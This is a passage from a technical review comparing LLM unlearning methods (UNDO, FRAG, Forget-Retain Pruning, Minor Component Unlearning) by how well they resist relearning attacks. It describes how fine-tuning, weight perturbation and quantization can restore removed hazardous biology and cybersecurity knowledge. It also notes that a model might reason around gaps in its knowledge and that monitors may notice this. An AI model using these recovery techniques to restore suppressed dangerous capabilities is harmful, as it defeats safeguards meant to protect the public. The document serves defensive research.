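The team tuned the competing methods reasonably well, trying twelve learning rates for UNDIAL and for each ordinary unlearning method, and eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise. It had chosen UNDO's α and β from a sweep on the same two tasks. But UNDO needed more compute, because its repair used a sizeable share of the pretraining text, while the other methods only fine-tuned the model briefly. The result supports UNDO for a developer who has enough compute for the repair, but it is little evidence of which method is best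 when compute is limited.

UNDO lost its lead on Gemma, where its trade-off was among the best for biology but only competitive for cybersecurity. The Gemma tests included SAM and RepNoise but not UNDIAL. The team also tried TAR but could not, in the time available, find settings that preserved general ability.

### What the tests leave out

Lee and colleagues tested only relearning attacks and acknowledge that UNDO might be vulnerable to other ways of eliciting a skill, such as jailbreaks. In the discussion of their blog summary, Fabien Roger said he would bet that UNDO makes jailbreaks harder even when the repair uses only about 1% of pretraining compute, but the team had not tested this. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, a routine way to run models on smaller machines, can also bring back suppressed knowledge, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A fresh student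 should be safe from this if the knowledge never reached its weights, but an UNDO student needs testing because it keeps a scaled-down remnant of the teacher.

In the hazardous-knowledge trial, the team used UNDO with mild damage (α = 0.25) and did not try Unlearn-and-Distill, the more thorough method. Their attacks stopped at 500 steps, a tenth of the length of the longest attacks Tamirisa and colleagues used. They also did not test whether relearning some hazardous facts brings back others, which the split into T and V would show.

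A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge by reasoning from related subjects or by searching the web. The team responds that this takes more effort and is easier for monitors to notice. That helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that has published the weights.

### Why distance is no substitute for an attack

Attacks take time, so a measurement that predicted their outcome would be useful. Distance from the original weights predicts the outcome poorly for language models. The 30 unlearned models in *Distance Is Not Enough* came from five methods, three forget-set sizes and two Llama models. The correlation between distance and recovered knowledge was −0.36 overall, −0.56 for the models with one billion weights and −0.17 for those with three billion.

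Even this modest correlation depends mostly on one method. Forget-Retain Pruning moves the model about a hundred times further than fine-tuning does, and the models it produces also resist relearning. Without them, the correlation falls to −0.10, and for the larger models it reverses sign.

Random noise can make a model look robust when it has barely forgotten anything. The experimenters added untargeted noise to the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved it 404 units from the original, close to the 443 units of a pruned model. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions was 56.2% before the attack and 53.5% after, compared with 58.3% for the original. By distance, or by the change under attack, it looked about as robust as the pruned model, but its accuracy held steady because the attack had almost no lost knowledge to restore.

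### Measuring where the weights changed

The paper's own predictor, mentioned earlier, is the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG. It gives each weight w two importance scores, based on the activity that reaches it on forget text (x_f) and on retain text (x_r):

F = |w| · x_f / x_r

R = |w| · x_r / x_f

Let D be the squared change that unlearning made to each weight. Then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

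where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and 0 when they have nothing in common. A high score means that the largest changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

In a made-up example, a model has two weights, both of size 1. The first receives four times as much activity on forget text as on retain text, and the second receives four times as much on retain text as on forget text. Their F scores are 4 and 0.25, and their R scores are 0.25 and 4.

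| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Distance moved | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |

By distance, the indiscriminate change of 10 looks best and the targeted change looks worst. FRAG reverses that order, with scores on the Qwen model of 0.39 for the noise and 9.20 for the pruned model (both multiplied by 100). Subtracting the R term is necessary, because the noise would otherwise have scored higher than the pruning.

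FRAG's correlation with recovery weakens only slightly, from −0.78 to −0.74, when the pruned models are excluded. Computing FRAG for the smallest model took 25 seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest attack. The result depends on how the formula defines importance. On the 15 smallest models, replacing activity with Fisher information, a common gradient-based measure, gave a correlation of +0.57, which is in the wrong direction. FRAG needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose its components.

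FRAG's main weakness for the methods in this report is that it can't distinguish between updates that change every weight. All the fine-tuning methods in the comparison scored close to zero, whether or not their models resisted relearning. Distillation into noised or fresh weights also changes every weight, and none of the 30 models came from distillation or resetting. FRAG might help a developer choose among several pruned candidates, but it can't replace an attack on a distilled student.

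Forget-Retain Pruning ranks the weights by F, with a small penalty for a high rank on R and a bonus for large weights, then sets the highest-ranked weights to zero. On the smaller Llama model, zeroing 3% of the feed-forward weights reduced the extraction score for the forgotten authors to 0.062, almost the same as for a model retrained without those authors. General usefulness fell to 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the retrained model. Zeroing 10% lowered extraction further but reduced usefulness to 0.14.

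Pruned models also eventually recover forgotten information. After ten passes of the combined attack, the pruned model's extraction score was 0.75, lower than the RMU model's 0.999 but about twice the retrained model's 0.365.

### A rival that resets nothing

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes Minor Component Unlearning, which doesn't damage weights or require distillation. The method starts from principal components, the directions along which a model's internal activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation on forget text. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along these directions, and a relearning attack often reverses more than 90% of that change. Relearning attacks reverse much less of the change along minor directions.

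A simplified analysis in the paper predicts this pattern. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that the attack has undone along direction k is approximately

1 − e^(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If c · σ_k² · T = 3 for a dominant direction, the attack has undone 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and the attack has undone only 3%. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights, so it explains the idea better than it predicts real attacks.

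Before computing the unlearning loss, the method removes the average and the strongest few directions from the activations. Training then has to change the minor directions to reduce that loss. The experimenters added the method to MLP Breaking, which pushes feed-forward layer outputs away from their original direction. They also combined it with CIR, which similarly filters the weight updates. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer on filtered WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%. The attacks followed the split into T and V.

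| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| With CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

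The full combination held up well and lowered the MMLU score only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7% for cybersecurity and 64.5% for biology. But most of the gain came from CIR, and the minor components helped little without it. SAM did better on cybersecurity, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that SAM gives only limited improvement. The held-out parts probably contained only about 40 cybersecurity and 30 biology questions, so small differences between the best rows mean little.

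Among models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, those unlearned with CIR alone scored 38.9% on cybersecurity afterwards, compared with 32.6% when minor components were added. The advantage of adding minor components also held in a harsher test, in which the attacker trained the unlearned model to imitate the original model's activations. An attacker who could do this would already have the original model, so the test is useful for finding hidden knowledge but is not a realistic threat.

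This is a serious alternative to distillation, tested on a much larger model than the Korean one. It also weakens the suspicion that no low-compute method applied after training can be robust. But the developer had listed and unlearned every fact in the test, including the held-out ones, whereas much of the knowledge in a dangerous field has never been listed. The experiments also had no retrained control and did not try perturbing the weights before relearning, the attack that exposed RepNoise's weakness.

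### Why scores from different papers don't compare

RMU appears in both 2026 papers, and both tested it on WMDP cybersecurity questions:

| Paper | Model | Original score | After RMU | After attack | MMLU points lost to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distance Is Not Enough* | Zephyr-7B | 44.6% | 27.0% | 42.4% | 1.2 |
| *Distance Is Not Enough* | Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.2% | 0.6 |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning* | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 12.3 |

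The attack restored 15, 7 and 26 points. RMU had removed much less on Qwen than on Llama to begin with, so these numbers alone don't show that it is nearly four times as robust on Qwen. The papers also used different metrics and attacks. *Distance Is Not Enough* counted correct answers on the benchmark, while *Robust LLM Unlearning* averaged the probability of the correct answer over a filtered subset of 203 questions. One attack made a single pass over retain data only, and the other trained repeatedly on forgotten facts.

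The UNDO results also differ in model size, repair budget and the rule for choosing the strongest attack, and they score Korean performance as a loss. The published figures therefore can't be used to rank UNDO against Forget-Retain Pruning or Minor Component Unlearning. A fair comparison would start all three from the same model and forget set, tune each until general ability falls by the same amount, and subject them to the same attacks, including weight perturbation. The Korean setup would be a good place to start because it already has an oracle and its full distillation runs are practical.
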